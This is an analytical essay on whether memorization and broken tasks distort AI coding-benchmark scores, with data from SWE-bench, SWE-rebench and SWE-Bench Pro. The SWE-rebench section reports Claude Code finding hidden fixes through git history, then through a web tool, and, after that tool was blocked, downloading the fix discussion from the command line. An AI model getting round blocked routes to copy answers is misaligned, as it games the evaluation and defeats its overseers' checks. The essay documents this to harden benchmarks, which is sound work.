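Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025), in *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, tried to separate these two kinds of knowledge by comparing different groups of problems. They gave ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic the name of a project and the text of an issue, and asked which file needed changing. The models could not see the code or a list of files. OpenAI's o3 did best on SWE-bench Verified, with 76% of its answers correct.

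In a second test, the researchers took a file, deleted the functions that the gold patch changes, and asked models to write them again from the issue and the rest of the file. They then measured how many five-token sequences in the result also appeared in the original.

| Source of the problems | Models named a right file | Highest overlap with the original functions |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 60–76% | 34.9% |
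| Other SWE-bench problems | 57–71% | 28.7% |
| Newer issues in the same projects | 50–68% | 18.2% |
| Issues in seven other popular projects | up to 53% | 13.9% |

Liang and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the twelve SWE-bench projects better than other well-known projects, such as NumPy and pandas, and the benchmark's own problems better still.

The file-naming test is weak evidence for the second conclusion. Even on newer issues, the models named a correct file up to 68% of the time, so most of their success may come from knowing how the projects organise their files. They scored eight points higher on the Verified problems, but that gap is about two standard errors and could have other causes. OpenAI chose the Verified problems partly for their clear descriptions, which should make the right file easier to guess. Newer issues may also concern files that did not exist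 when the models learned about the project. Some issues mention the file they are about, but this does not explain the pattern, which remained when those issues were left out.

The results for rewritten functions are harder to explain without memory. Overlap on newer issues from the same projects was about half that on Verified, and no higher than on RefactorBench, which uses other projects. General familiarity with Django or SymPy was evidently not enough to reproduce the code. However, most of each deleted function was probably public before the fix, so a high overlap may come from memory of the project's old code.

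A third test gave models only the code just before each change in the gold patch and asked them to continue it. Claude 4 Opus reproduced at least one changed passage exactly in 31.6% of the Verified problems, compared with 12.1% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 11.7% for o3-mini. But some changes are only a line or two long, and a model that programs better will guess more of them. Liang and colleagues report this test only for Verified, so there are no results on newer issues from which to estimate how often models guess correctly.

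### Solving the same problem several times

A model that recites a fix should write the same code every time, while a model that works one out should vary. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Verification*, turned this idea into a test. Claude Opus 4.6 attempted nine SWE-bench Verified problems five times each. Every attempt was a new conversation that contained the text of the issue but no code. Song then calculated

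contamination score = 0.5g + 0.3(1 − D) + 0.2(1 − s),

where g is the average similarity to the gold patch, D is how much the five answers differ from each other, and s is how much their similarity to the gold patch varies. The score is 1 if all five answers copy the gold patch.

The two Django problems whose fixes GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash had recited for OpenAI scored 1.00 and 0.96. Claude wrote identical patches all five times, took about five seconds and began without any analysis. The patches fitted Django's code exactly and passed the hidden tests in separate runs, so the model must have learned the files well. On the Astropy problem that Claude Opus 4.5 had appeared to remember, Opus 4.6 analysed the issue and wrote five different solutions. The problem scored 0.51, about the same as the controls. Contamination may differ between the two versions, or the earlier evidence may have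 come from knowledge of Astropy's old code.

The method can easily misclassify a short, simple answer as memorized. Small differences between runs grow as a model writes more, and Claude's answers to the two Django problems averaged 154 and 256 tokens, compared with more than 1,000 for the problems that Song judged clean. The control problems were also hard, and most models on public leaderboards failed them. A better control would be new problems with equally short fixes. The method would also miss a model that remembers how a fix works but writes it differently each time.

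Song reports a perfect separation between contaminated and clean problems, with a p-value of 0.012. That figure means little, because Song assigned problems to the two groups partly on the basis of the behavior that the score measures. Song had not originally suspected one of the problems in the contaminated group. Claude gave almost the same answer to it five times, but that answer was unlike the gold patch. Claude may have memorized another solution, or it may just tend toward one approach.

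### Comparing solutions with the gold patch

Testers can also check the solutions a model submits during an ordinary test. *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) did this for a benchmark whose tasks include reorganising code and writing tests. Experts wrote new task descriptions, but the solutions already existed in public projects. For every successful attempt, the researchers compared the lines the model added with the lines the gold patch adds. They used Jaccard similarity, which is the number of lines that appear in both patches divided by the number that appear in either.

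On the reorganising tasks, the average similarity to the gold patches was 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.35 for GPT-5.4. On the test-writing tasks, it was between 0.08 and 0.11 for Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4. Raghavendra and colleagues found no clear evidence of memorization, because a model that reproduced gold patches would have had many scores near 1.

The similarity scores for reorganising code are less reassuring than they appear, because Claude's average of 0.51 means sharing about two-thirds of the lines when the two patches are equally long. For example, if two patches each add 100 lines and have 68 in common, they contain 132 distinct lines in total, and their similarity is 68/132, or 0.52. A few exact copies could also go unnoticed in an average that includes many original solutions.

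High similarity doesn't prove that a model remembered the code. Reorganising code often means moving existing lines to a new place, and many of the task descriptions specify the names and inputs of the new functions, so two programmers who had never seen each other's work would still share many lines. Low similarity doesn't rule out memory, because a model can express a remembered idea in new code. Raghavendra and colleagues acknowledge that their check doesn't prove the benchmark is free of contamination.

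### Disguising the project

If memory helps a model solve a problem, changing the parts that it remembers should lower its score. SchrodingerRepo, the system that Chen and colleagues built, disguises both the issue and the project's code while leaving the bug in place. It makes four kinds of change:

1. An AI model rewords the issue, and a second model and a human engineer check that nothing important is missing.
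2. The system renames the project's own files, classes and functions. For example, Django's `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`. The model sees only the new names, and the software translates its commands back into the old ones.
3. Functions and classes appear in a different order within the files that the gold patch changes.
4. An AI model rewrites the code around the bug so that it looks different but behaves the same.

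For the last two changes, the researchers ran the project's tests to confirm that working features still worked and that the bug was still there. Reviewers also inspected 100 examples of each kind of change. Each problem had three disguised versions, and the reported score is the average across the three.

All four models they tested did worse on the disguised version of SWE-bench Verified:

| Model | Original | Disguised | Change | Change from renaming alone | Average actions per problem |
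|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% | −8.4 points | −7.4 points | 20 → 33 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 46.8% | 35.6% | −11.2 points | −6.4 points | 11 → 20 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | −6.0 points | −6.0 points | 46 → 100 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 56.7% | 42.3% | −14.4 points | – | 51 → 92 |

Gemini's result is not comparable with the others because Chen and colleagues tested the model only on the 300 problems that showed the strongest signs of leakage in their memory probe.

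Renaming caused most of the drop in scores. Rewording the issue made no difference to the two GPT models and lowered DeepSeek's score by two points. Reordering or rewriting code lowered each model's score by 0.8 to 3.4 points. The models also needed more steps, and for GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek, more than 80% of the extra steps went into exploring the project. In one Django problem, a model working on the original code searched for a familiar term and found the right file almost at once. On the disguised code, it needed 217 actions instead of 37 to produce the same patch.

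Another possible explanation is that the disguise makes the problems harder for everyone. A programmer can tell from the name `QuerySet`, but not from `LedgerSuite`, that the code deals with database queries. To test this explanation, Chen and colleagues disguised 110 issues from the SWE-rebench benchmark that users had posted after GPT-5.4 mini's release. GPT-5.4 mini solved 19 of them (17.27%) both with and without the disguise, though it needed 8% more actions with it. The researchers conclude that the disguise removes familiar clues without making the problems harder to solve.

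This control is too small to be conclusive. GPT-5.4 mini lost 24% of its successes on SWE-bench Verified. If the disguise had the same proportional effect on the new issues, the model would solve between 14 and 15 problems instead of 19, a drop of about four points. If the two runs gave different results on a tenth of the 110 problems, the standard error of the difference would be √(0.1/110), or 3.0 points, so a real drop of four points could easily have gone undetected. The control does make a drop as large as the original 11 points unlikely, but it covers only one model, and the low starting score left little room for a drop.

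A related test suggests that the disguise can lower scores even when there is no gold patch to recall. The researchers asked GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V4 Flash 144 questions about the code of three projects that are not part of SWE-bench. When the projects were disguised, GPT-5.4 mini's score fell from 70.4 to 65.7 out of 100, while DeepSeek's fell by only half a point. GPT-5.4 mini may have been trained on these projects, or the new names may have confused it.

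Even if the whole drop on SWE-bench comes from lost familiarity, that familiarity includes both memory of particular fixes and general knowledge of Django and the other projects. General knowledge helps anyone who works on Django, so a score that includes it is not necessarily too high. Disguising new Django issues would help to separate the two, because a model could know the project but not the fix.

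The drops also differ between models, so familiarity can change the gaps between their scores. DeepSeek's lead over GPT-5.4 mini grew from 26.0 points to 31.2. GPT-5.4 mini went from leading GPT-5.1 by 2.2 points to trailing it by 0.6, although differences that small could be due to chance. DeepSeek took far more steps than the GPT models and may have recovered the missing information by searching longer, so its smaller drop doesn't prove that it had memorized less.

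### Filters that developers run on their own models

Developers know what was in their training data and can compare several of their own models on the same problems. Anthropic checked Claude Mythos Preview for memorized solutions on SWE-bench Verified, SWE-Bench Pro and a multilingual version of SWE-bench (*System Card*, 2026). A Claude model compared every submitted patch with the gold patch and estimated the probability that the solution came from memory. It looked for signs such as distinctive comments and was instructed to ignore similarities that any competent programmer would produce. A simpler program also looked for copied comments.

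Anthropic then removed every problem on which any attempt by any of the compared models looked suspicious, and recalculated the scores. Since no single threshold for suspicion is clearly right, it repeated this across the whole range of thresholds. Before filtering, Mythos Preview led Claude Opus 4.6 by 13.1 points on Verified, 24.4 on Pro and 9.5 on the multilingual test. Filtering at a threshold of 0.7 removed between 8% and 15% of each benchmark and narrowed the lead by at most 3.5 points. Mythos Preview kept a large lead at every threshold except those that left fewer than about 30 problems, where the results were unstable.

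The filter found some signs of memorization. As Anthropic put the problems it had flagged back into the test, the older models' scores fell, while Mythos Preview's stayed about the same. These problems were therefore harder than average for the older models but not for Mythos Preview. Anthropic acknowledges that Mythos Preview may have memorized solutions to some of them.

A detector that misses most memorized solutions could produce the same graph. Suppose an old model solves 400 of 500 problems, and a new one solves the same 400 plus 50 more that it memorized. The new model leads by 90% to 80%. The detector recognises only ten of the 50 and gives the other 40 a near-zero probability of being memorized, because the model wrote those solutions in its own words. Removing the ten leaves scores of 89.8% and 81.6%. The new model would still lead by more than eight points, and would stay ahead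 at almost any threshold, even though none of its lead comes from greater ability.

Anthropic concedes that its detectors are imperfect, but points out that Mythos Preview also improved on internal coding benchmarks that are not in any training data. This is stronger evidence than the graph because it doesn't depend on recognizing memorized code. Memorization is therefore unlikely to explain the whole lead, but the internal results can't show how many of the 13.1 points on SWE-bench Verified come from it. Outsiders also can't repeat the test, because the problems are private.

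Anthropic has continued to screen its models this way. According to Raghavendra and colleagues, the release notes for Claude Opus 4.7 describe a check of the same three benchmarks that leaves out problems that show signs of memorization.

### When does memory raise a score?

A model's training data may include a problem that the model didn't memorize, and a model may have memorized the solution to a problem it could have solved anyway. Evidence of exposure or memorization is therefore not enough to show that a score is too high.

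Anthropic found that Mythos Preview's training data contained the text of most of the questions and answers in CharXiv, a test about reading charts, but this did not appear to raise the model's score. Anthropic changed 100 questions so that they had different answers but about the same difficulty, for example by asking about the second-lowest line on a chart instead of the second-highest. Mythos Preview, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro all scored higher on the changed questions than on the originals. Unless the changed questions happened to be easier, memorized answers contributed little to the original scores.

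A model can also recall the gold patch too late to affect its score. On one SWE-bench problem, Mythos Preview worked out and tested its own solution, then seemed to remember the gold patch and submitted a version with exactly the same helper functions. Its own solution might well have passed.

Memory is most likely to raise a score when the hidden tests require something that the issue doesn't mention. The tests for one Django problem require a new parameter, `edit_only`, that the issue doesn't explicitly ask for. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added that parameter around version 4.1. OpenAI gives this example from 31 problems that GPT-5.2 solved even though the company considered them almost impossible. If all 31 successes depended on memory, they added 6.2 points to the model's score on SWE-bench Verified, while only 0.8 points separated the five leading models in spring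 2026.

Those 31 problems still can't show whether contamination made the five scores similar. That depends on how many of the 31 the other four models also solved from memory, which OpenAI did not publish.

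## Do scores spread out on problems the models cannot have seen?

Memory probes and disguised code leave room for doubt. A simpler check is to test models on problems that appeared after their training data ended. A model cannot have memorized the fix for a bug that nobody had reported by then. If contamination has been hiding differences between models, those differences should appear on these newer problems.

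### Comparing old problems with new ones

A time-split test gives the same models two sets of problems, one published before their training data end and one published after. For two models A and B, the result that matters most is

change in gap = (A_new − B_new) − (A_old − B_old).

Suppose both models score 80% on the old problems, but A scores 65% and B 55% on the new ones, so the gap grows by ten points. If the new problems are harder, both scores fall, and only part of the effect of difficulty cancels out in the formula.

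Two models whose training data end at different times allow a cleaner comparison. If model A's data end in January and model B's in July, problems from February to June are new to A but may be familiar to B. If B improves relative to A only on those problems, and the gain disappears on problems from August, difficulty is unlikely to explain the change, because both models attempted the same problems.

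### Contest problems

Programming contests suit this method because every problem has an exact publication date. In March 2023 the engineer Horace He tested GPT-4 on some of the easiest problems from the contest website Codeforces. It solved all ten from before 2021 and none of the ten recent ones. GPT-4's training data ended in September 2021. If the two groups had been equally hard for it, a split this complete would happen by chance about once in 92,000 times. A test of one model can't show whether contamination changes the gaps between models.

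*LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) made the comparison routine. It collects problems from Codeforces and two similar websites, LeetCode and AtCoder, and records the date of each contest. One DeepSeek coding model, released shortly after September 2023, did much worse on LeetCode problems from that month onward than on earlier ones. Its scores on the other sites stayed fairly steady, which suggests it had learned LeetCode problems in particular.

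The multilingual version of LiveCodeBench has results up to May 2025. Ivanova and colleagues plotted the average monthly scores of their ten best models and found step-like drops around the dates when the models' training data end. They attribute the higher scores on older problems to contamination. Their Python results for two periods show what happened to the gaps:

| Model | October 2024 – February 2025 | February – May 2025 | Change |
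|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 64.3% | 57.6% | −6.7 points |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.0% | 55.0% | −6.0 points |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.7% | 53.5% | −3.2 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.1% | 46.3% | −2.8 points |
| Seed-Coder-8B | 19.8% | 22.1% | +2.3 points |

All four Qwen3 models scored lower on the newer problems, and the gap between the largest and smallest models narrowed from 15.2 points to 11.3. The larger models may have memorized more of the old problems, as in the experiments with deliberate contamination. The newer problems may also have been harder in a way that lowered the stronger models' scores most. Seed-Coder scored slightly higher on the newer problems, but this is weak evidence against a general rise in difficulty, because a model that solves only a fifth of the problems is mostly solving the easy ones.

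### New GitHub issues every month

SWE-rebench applies the same idea to real software projects (Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues, 2025). Nebius, the cloud computing company that built it, started with about 450,000 pull requests linked to issues in more than 30,000 Python projects. It kept the about 153,400 that resolved an issue, added or changed tests and affected no more than 15 files.

An AI model then read each project's documentation and wrote instructions for installing it. If the installation failed, the model used the error messages to try again. This worked for at least one task in 31% of the projects. Finally, the software ran each task's tests with and without the human fix, and kept the task only if at least one test failed without the fix and all of them passed with it. This left 21,336 tasks from 3,468 projects, compared with SWE-bench's 12 projects. The first leaderboard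 used 294 of these tasks.

Nebius runs every model itself in one simple harness, with the same prompts and a 128,000-token limit on how much text the model can consider at once. Each model gets five attempts per task. SWE-rebench acknowledges that a harness tuned to a particular model could raise its score. In a talk about the project, *SWE-rebench*, Badertdinov (2026) described a monthly round that tested about 30 models on issues from the previous month.

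The 2025 paper compared several open models on SWE-bench Verified and on new issues:

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | New issues, March–April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (March 2025 version) | 39.7% | 21.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024 version) | 35.2% | 21.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.1% | 11.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 16.0% | 12.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 11.3% | 9.3% |

The newer DeepSeek model led the older one by 4.5 points on the old problems but trailed it by 0.6 on the new ones. This would happen if the newer model had learned more of SWE-bench. However, the reported percentages imply only 105 new tasks, so the 5.1-point change is little more than one standard error. The range of all five scores also shrank, from 28 points to less than 13. Badertdinov and colleagues conclude only that contamination might have inflated some of the old scores.

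The gap between two models can also differ from one batch of new issues to another. GPT-4.1 led the December version of DeepSeek-V3 by 12.0 points on issues from January 2025 and by 4.8 points on issues from March and April. Both batches were new to both models, because OpenAI says GPT-4.1's training data ends in June 2024 and DeepSeek released its model before either batch existed. The seven-point change must therefore have come from chance, difficulty or the choice of projects, which could also produce a change that large between an old set and a new one.

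### The spring 2026 models on new issues

Four of the five models that were within a point of each other on SWE-bench Verified in spring 2026 have since been tested on SWE-rebench. The fifth, Kimi K2.6, was not in the batches below. The February scores come from the leaderboard, SWE-rebench (2026). The January scores come from AI-Radar (2026), a news site, and from Wizwand's *Software Engineering on SWE-rebench January 2026 (test)* (2026), which lists published results. The leaderboard's own notes confirm Claude Opus 4.6's first place in January and the scores of the two Kimi models. Vals AI obtained the SWE-bench Verified scores in its common harness.

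| Model | SWE-bench Verified (500 tasks) | January 2026 (48 tasks) | February 2026 (57 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.2% | 51.7% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 75.8% | 51.0% | 64.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.8% | – | 62.3% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 74.2% | 39.6% | 54.6% |
| GLM-5 | 71.4% | 42.1% | 62.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 70.0% | 37.9% | 58.5% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 60.2% | 43.8% | 57.4% |

GPT-5.2's scores on new issues are at medium effort. At extra-high effort it scored 51.7% in January, level with Opus 4.6.

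GPT-5.2 scored within a point of Opus 4.6 in both months, while MiniMax M2.5 trailed Opus 4.6 by 12.1 points in the first month and 10.7 in the second. On SWE-bench Verified, MiniMax had reported a score for M2.5 only 0.6 points below Anthropic's figure for Opus 4.6. AI Productivity (2026) argues that the difference between old and new results reveals something about how some models got their scores.

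MiniMax M2.5 is probably worse than Opus 4.6 on these new issues. In February the gap was only six tasks, but over both months it averages 11.3 points on 105 tasks. By Wang's rule of thumb, the standard error is about 4.8 points, less than half the gap.

It is less certain that the gap grew, because whether the change is significant depends on the harness used for the old test, SWE-bench Verified. Opus 4.6 already led MiniMax M2.5 by 4.0 points in Vals AI's harness, which implies that the gap grew by 7.3 points, or 1.4 standard errors. In the "Bash Only" results that Willison published, MiniMax M2.5 was 0.2 points ahead, which implies growth of 11.5 points, or 2.2 standard errors.

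Other trailing models also narrowed the gap between January and February. GLM-5 went from 9.6 points behind Opus 4.6 to 2.5, and Kimi K2.5 went from 13.8 to 6.8. But SWE-rebench changed its harness between those months. It dropped a worked example from the prompt, lifted a limit of 80 steps per task, and for some tasks began to supply the names of functions that the hidden tests call. An earlier GLM model had often run into the step limit, so lifting it may have helped GLM-5. The harness changes may also explain part of the rise in every model's score.

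The harness also affected scores in the February results. Opus 4.6 scored 65.3% in the common harness but 58.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding tool. According to SWE-rebench, such tools sometimes ask a question or wait for confirmation, which can end an automated run before the model has changed any code.

Models chosen because they tied on one test will tend to spread out on a second, since their scores have little room to move closer together and any chance error or difference in skills can separate them. This also happens when the models are chosen by their scores on the new test. GPT-5.4, GLM-5, GLM-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored within half a point of each other on the new issues in February, but between 71.4% and 78.8% on SWE-bench Verified. A wide gap on the old problems can also narrow on the new ones. Kimi K2 Thinking was 18 points behind Opus 4.6 on the old problems but only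 7.9 behind on the new ones.

SWE-rebench has since moved to larger batches. AI-Radar's *SWE-rebench Leaderboard* (2026) describes 110 new tasks from March, April and part of May. TheWinCentral reports that in later runs GPT-5.5 scored 58.9% at medium effort and 62.7% at extra-high effort, and that even at medium effort it solved more tasks than Claude Opus 4.8 did at high effort. On SWE-bench Verified, by contrast, Vals AI scored Opus 4.8 six points higher than GPT-5.5. The size of the reversal is unclear because TheWinCentral gives no score for Opus 4.8 on the new tasks.

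### Are the new problems simply harder?

Most of these models score at least ten points lower on new issues than on SWE-bench Verified, even with the more generous harness of February 2026. The way SWE-rebench selects its tasks may partly explain the gap. Badertdinov said in the talk that tasks every model solves do little to tell models apart, and that the team checks whether the final tasks are challenging enough.

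Removing easy tasks widens the gap between models' scores even without contamination. Suppose two models solve 80 and 76 of 100 tasks. If a tester removes 35 tasks that both solve, the models solve 45 and 41 of the remaining 65, or 69% and 63%. The gap grows from four points to six.

Harder problems can also narrow the gap between two models' scores. Nebius' *OpenHands trajectories with Qwen3 Coder 480B* reports scores for two small models on 484 SWE-bench Verified problems and 49 new issues from September 2025, using the same harness for both sets. Qwen3-Coder-30B fell from 51.9% to 28.7%, and a general-purpose Qwen3 model of the same size fell from 25.2% to 11.8%, so the gap shrank from 26.7 points to 16.9. On the logistic scale, however, the difference in ability hardly changed, from 1.2 units to 1.1, which is almost exactly what would happen if the new issues were harder by the same amount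 for both models.

The benchmarks also draw on different projects, with 12 well-known ones in SWE-bench Verified and 46 in the February set. The experiments with SchrodingerRepo suggest that familiarity with a project helps a model even when it can't recall the fix. Models could therefore do worse on SWE-rebench because they know the projects less well, and this could affect some models more than others.

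### New problems whose answers are within reach

A recent problem may still be in a model's training data. Developers often don't say exactly when their data end, so Ivanova and colleagues had to use estimates. SWE-rebench uses the model's release date and marks a result as possibly contaminated if any task is older than the model. This rule is cautious, since developers usually stop collecting most of their data months before release. Under it, GPT-5.2 is the only one of the four spring models whose February result is certainly clean. GPT-5.4 came out after all the February issues had appeared, but it scored 1.6 points lower than GPT-5.2 at the same effort, so there is no sign that exposure to them raised its score.

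A model can also find the answer during the test. To set up a task, the SWE-rebench team restored the project's code to its state before the human fix, but later changes remained in the project's stored history. Claude Code listed that history with the command `git log --all`, found the fix and copied it. After the team deleted the later history, Claude Code used a web tool to read the discussion of the fix on GitHub. When the team blocked that tool, Claude Code downloaded the same discussion from the command line.

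Badertdinov suspects that stronger models may be better at finding such shortcuts. If so, these leaks would widen the gap on fresh problems for a reason unrelated to programming ability. The team now deletes later history, inspects records of the models' actions, and has disabled web search in Claude Code. CAIS warns of the same problem in simple harnesses that give a model unrestricted command-line access.

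### Code that was never public

Problems drawn from private code don't have to be newer than a model's training data, because neither the problem nor the solution has ever been on the public internet. Specific Labs built Real-SWE, released in September 2026, from code it licensed from companies. The code includes an event-planning app with more than 200,000 users and a financial service that has processed over 100,000 bank statements. In one task, a billing system is sending invoices without tax. The model has to work out how each business handles tax, query the right outside service, leave exempt customers untaxed and report each sale once the invoice is settled.

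Specific Labs tested eight combinations of model and harness on ten tasks, with eight attempts per task. Five of the models also have SWE-bench Verified scores from Vals AI:

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | Real-SWE |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.2% | 16.2% |
| Grok 4.6 | 95.6% | 23.8% |
| GLM 5.3 | 95.4% | 28.8% |
| Kimi K3 | 93.4% | 18.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 80.0% | 31.2% |

The models rank in almost the reverse order on the private test, Real-SWE, with GPT-5.6 Sol falling from first on the old public test to last and Gemini 3.8 Flash rising from last to first. Contamination could produce this pattern, but so could chance, because Real-SWE has few tasks. Gemini's 15-point lead over GPT-5.6 Sol there is about one standard error, or 12 more successes in 80 attempts, which could all come from two tasks. Real-SWE also tests different skills, often in languages other than Python, and runs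 most models in their own developers' harnesses.

The three other models on Real-SWE were also in the disputed DeepSWE comparison of September 2026, where Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 had the highest reported score, eight points ahead of Claude Fable 5.1. On Real-SWE, Fable 5.1 came first with 38.8%, GPT-6 Astra scored 33.8% and Muse Spark 23.8%. With ten tasks, Fable's 15-point lead over Muse Spark is again only about one standard error.

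SWE-Bench Pro, from the data company Scale AI, has a larger private part. CodeSOTA counts 1,865 problems, divided into public, commercial and held-out groups. The commercial group has 276 tasks from startups' private code. When Scale launched the benchmark in September 2025, it reported that GPT-5 solved 23.1% of the public tasks and 14.9% of the commercial ones, while Claude Opus 4.1 solved 22.7% and 17.8%. GPT-5 therefore led by 0.4 points on the public tasks and trailed by 2.9 on the commercial ones. This 3.3-point change is only a little larger than its standard error of about 2.7 points. Both models did worse on the private code, but that may be because startups' code is harder to understand than the code of well-documented public projects.

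### Matching old and new problems for difficulty

To separate contamination from difficulty, a tester would need old and new problems that are equally hard for a model that has seen neither. Both sets should come from the same projects and pass through the same filters. The tester could measure difficulty with models released before any of the problems appeared, or ask programmers to estimate how long each task would take. The tester would then run newer models on both sets in the same harness. If the gap between their scores is larger on the new problems than on the matched old ones, contamination is the likely explanation.

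Such a test needs many problems, because both gaps contain chance errors. If two models disagree on a share d of the problems and each set has n of them, the standard error of the change in the gap is √(2d/n). For a change g to equal two standard errors, each set needs

n = 8d/g²

problems. With d at 16%, detecting a five-point change takes 512 problems in each set, about ten times as many as SWE-rebench used in January or February. Pooling the months would help. Andriushchenko (2026) published 860 SWE-rebench tasks, sorted by month. Two sets of 430 would be enough to detect a change of about 5.5 points.

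Vals AI's results allow a rough version of this comparison. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 75% of the medium tasks, which should take 15 minutes to an hour, and 43% of the long ones, which should take one to four hours. On a mix of 70% medium and 30% long tasks, it would score 65.4%, almost the same as its score on the new issues in February. Applying the same mix to other models' results predicts their scores on old problems of similar difficulty.

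| Model | Old problems, harder mix | New issues, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 65.4% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 61.8% | 64.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.5% | 62.3% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 61.1% | 54.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 61.8% | 52.5% |
| GLM-5 | 59.1% | 62.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 52.1% | 60.9% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 43.5% | 57.4% |

MiniMax M2.5 scored 6.5 points lower on the new issues than on the harder mix of old ones. The same calculation for January gives a shortfall of about seven points. Over both months together, the shortfall is about 1.4 standard errors, which is only weak evidence that contamination raised its score on the old issues. Gemini 3 Flash had a larger shortfall, so the models that did worse on the new issues include one from a leading American company.

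Three other followers did better on the new issues than expected from the old ones, Kimi K2 Thinking by 14 points. Contamination of these models' old scores can't explain that. Opus 4.6 may have memorized more of the old problems than they did, but the two harnesses may also have suited the models differently. The match is rough because it relies on one model's scores and only 42 long tasks. It doesn't support a general rule that leaders stay together on fresh problems while followers drop back. But GPT-5.2 stayed level with Opus 4.6 in both months, so contamination probably wasn't hiding a large difference between those two.

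## What do broken tasks and faulty tests do to scores near the top?

Broken tasks can distort scores even when no model has seen the problems before. OpenAI checked two leading benchmarks for such tasks in 2026 and then withdrew its support for both.

### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the benchmark. It ran its older model o3 on the problems 64 times and picked out the 138 it did not solve consistently. At least six experienced software engineers independently reviewed each problem, and another team checked every flaw they reported.

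The reviewers found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests accept only one way of writing a solution when the description allows others. One example comes from pylint, a program that checks Python code for mistakes. A user complained that its diagram tool ignored type hints, the notes in code about what kind of value a variable holds. The developers' fix included a new function, `get_annotation`, and the hidden tests import it by name, although the user never mentioned it. A model that fixes the diagrams correctly but doesn't create a function with that name will still fail, because the test file crashes before it checks anything.

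Another 26 problems had tests that were too wide, checking for things the description doesn't ask for. For example, a single SymPy pull request fixed three separate faults in the function `nthroot_mod`. The benchmark's description covers only one of them, a missing root, but the tests cover all three. Models often fixed the described fault and failed the tests for the other two. The last seven problems had other flaws.

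OpenAI reviewed the benchmark in 2024 to remove these flaws, but at least 82 of the 500 problems still had them. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, asked other companies to do the same, and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead.

### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

The next day, a post on the forum LessWrong, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, warned against the switch. Its author had used Claude to check 100 random tasks, and the most common fault was tests that barely checked the required feature. One task is to let people register on a forum with an invitation and no email address, but both of its tests supply an email address. Another task, from flipt, a tool for switching software features on and off, has tests that require a wrong answer. Flipt's developers had mistakenly made "is not one of" do the same as "is one of". They later fixed the mistake, but the benchmark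 still had the old tests.

Frontier scores on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Some of that rise may come from better harnesses. Scale Labs reports that GPT-5 scored the initial 23.3% in a harness called SWE-Agent, and CAIS found that GPT-5 scored about 25 points higher in OpenAI's Codex than in a plain command-line harness.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, from July 2026, describes a second audit. An automated filter analyzed each task's instructions and tests, along with models' attempts to solve it, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. The flagged tasks then went through two separate reviews. In one, AI agents ran the tests, searched the project's code and studied the failed attempts. A researcher then made the final decisions, judging 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, five engineers examined each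 flagged task and formed their own view before seeing the filter's analysis. They judged 249 tasks broken, or 34.1%.

OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro were broken, retracted its recommendation of the benchmark and did not name a replacement. Some tests were too strict, and some descriptions left out requirements that nobody could reasonably infer. Other tests checked too little, and a few descriptions pointed models toward the wrong behavior. In one task from a library catalogue, the description calls for a single space but the hidden test requires two, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

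### Scores above the supposed limit

If no model could solve any of the 82 flawed problems in SWE-bench Verified, the highest possible score would be 418 out of 500, or 83.6%. The five close scores from spring 2026 lie just below that limit. A model with 80.8% would have solved 404 of the 418 sound problems, or 97%, so a ceiling effect could have occurred even though the score seemed to leave plenty of room for improvement.

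But models have since scored well above the limit. Anthropic reported 93.9% for Claude Mythos Preview, and Vals AI scored Claude Opus 5 at 97.0%. The table shows the fewest broken tasks a model could have passed to reach its score, assuming it solved every sound one.

| Benchmark | Broken tasks | Limit if nobody can solve them | Reported score | Broken tasks passed, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
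| SWE-bench Verified | 82 of 500 | 83.6% | 93.9% | about 52 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 82 of 500 | 83.6% | 97.0% | 67 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, count by agents and researcher | 200 of 731 | 72.6% | 80.3% | 56 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, count by engineers | 249 of 731 | 65.9% | 80.3% | 105 |

One explanation is that many of these tasks are solvable. OpenAI selected problems that o3 did not solve consistently, so the selection would include any that it solved in only some of its 64 runs. A solution can also pass a narrow test by happening to match the details the test checks. The name `get_annotation` is a reasonable guess for a function that reads type annotations, and it follows the pattern of `get_visibility`, a function in the same file. A model that picks up a project's conventions could pass a fair number of narrow tests this way.

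Good guessing probably explains less on SWE-Bench Pro. The agents in the July audit could search each project's code, which helped them tell which missing requirements a careful programmer could infer and which nobody could.

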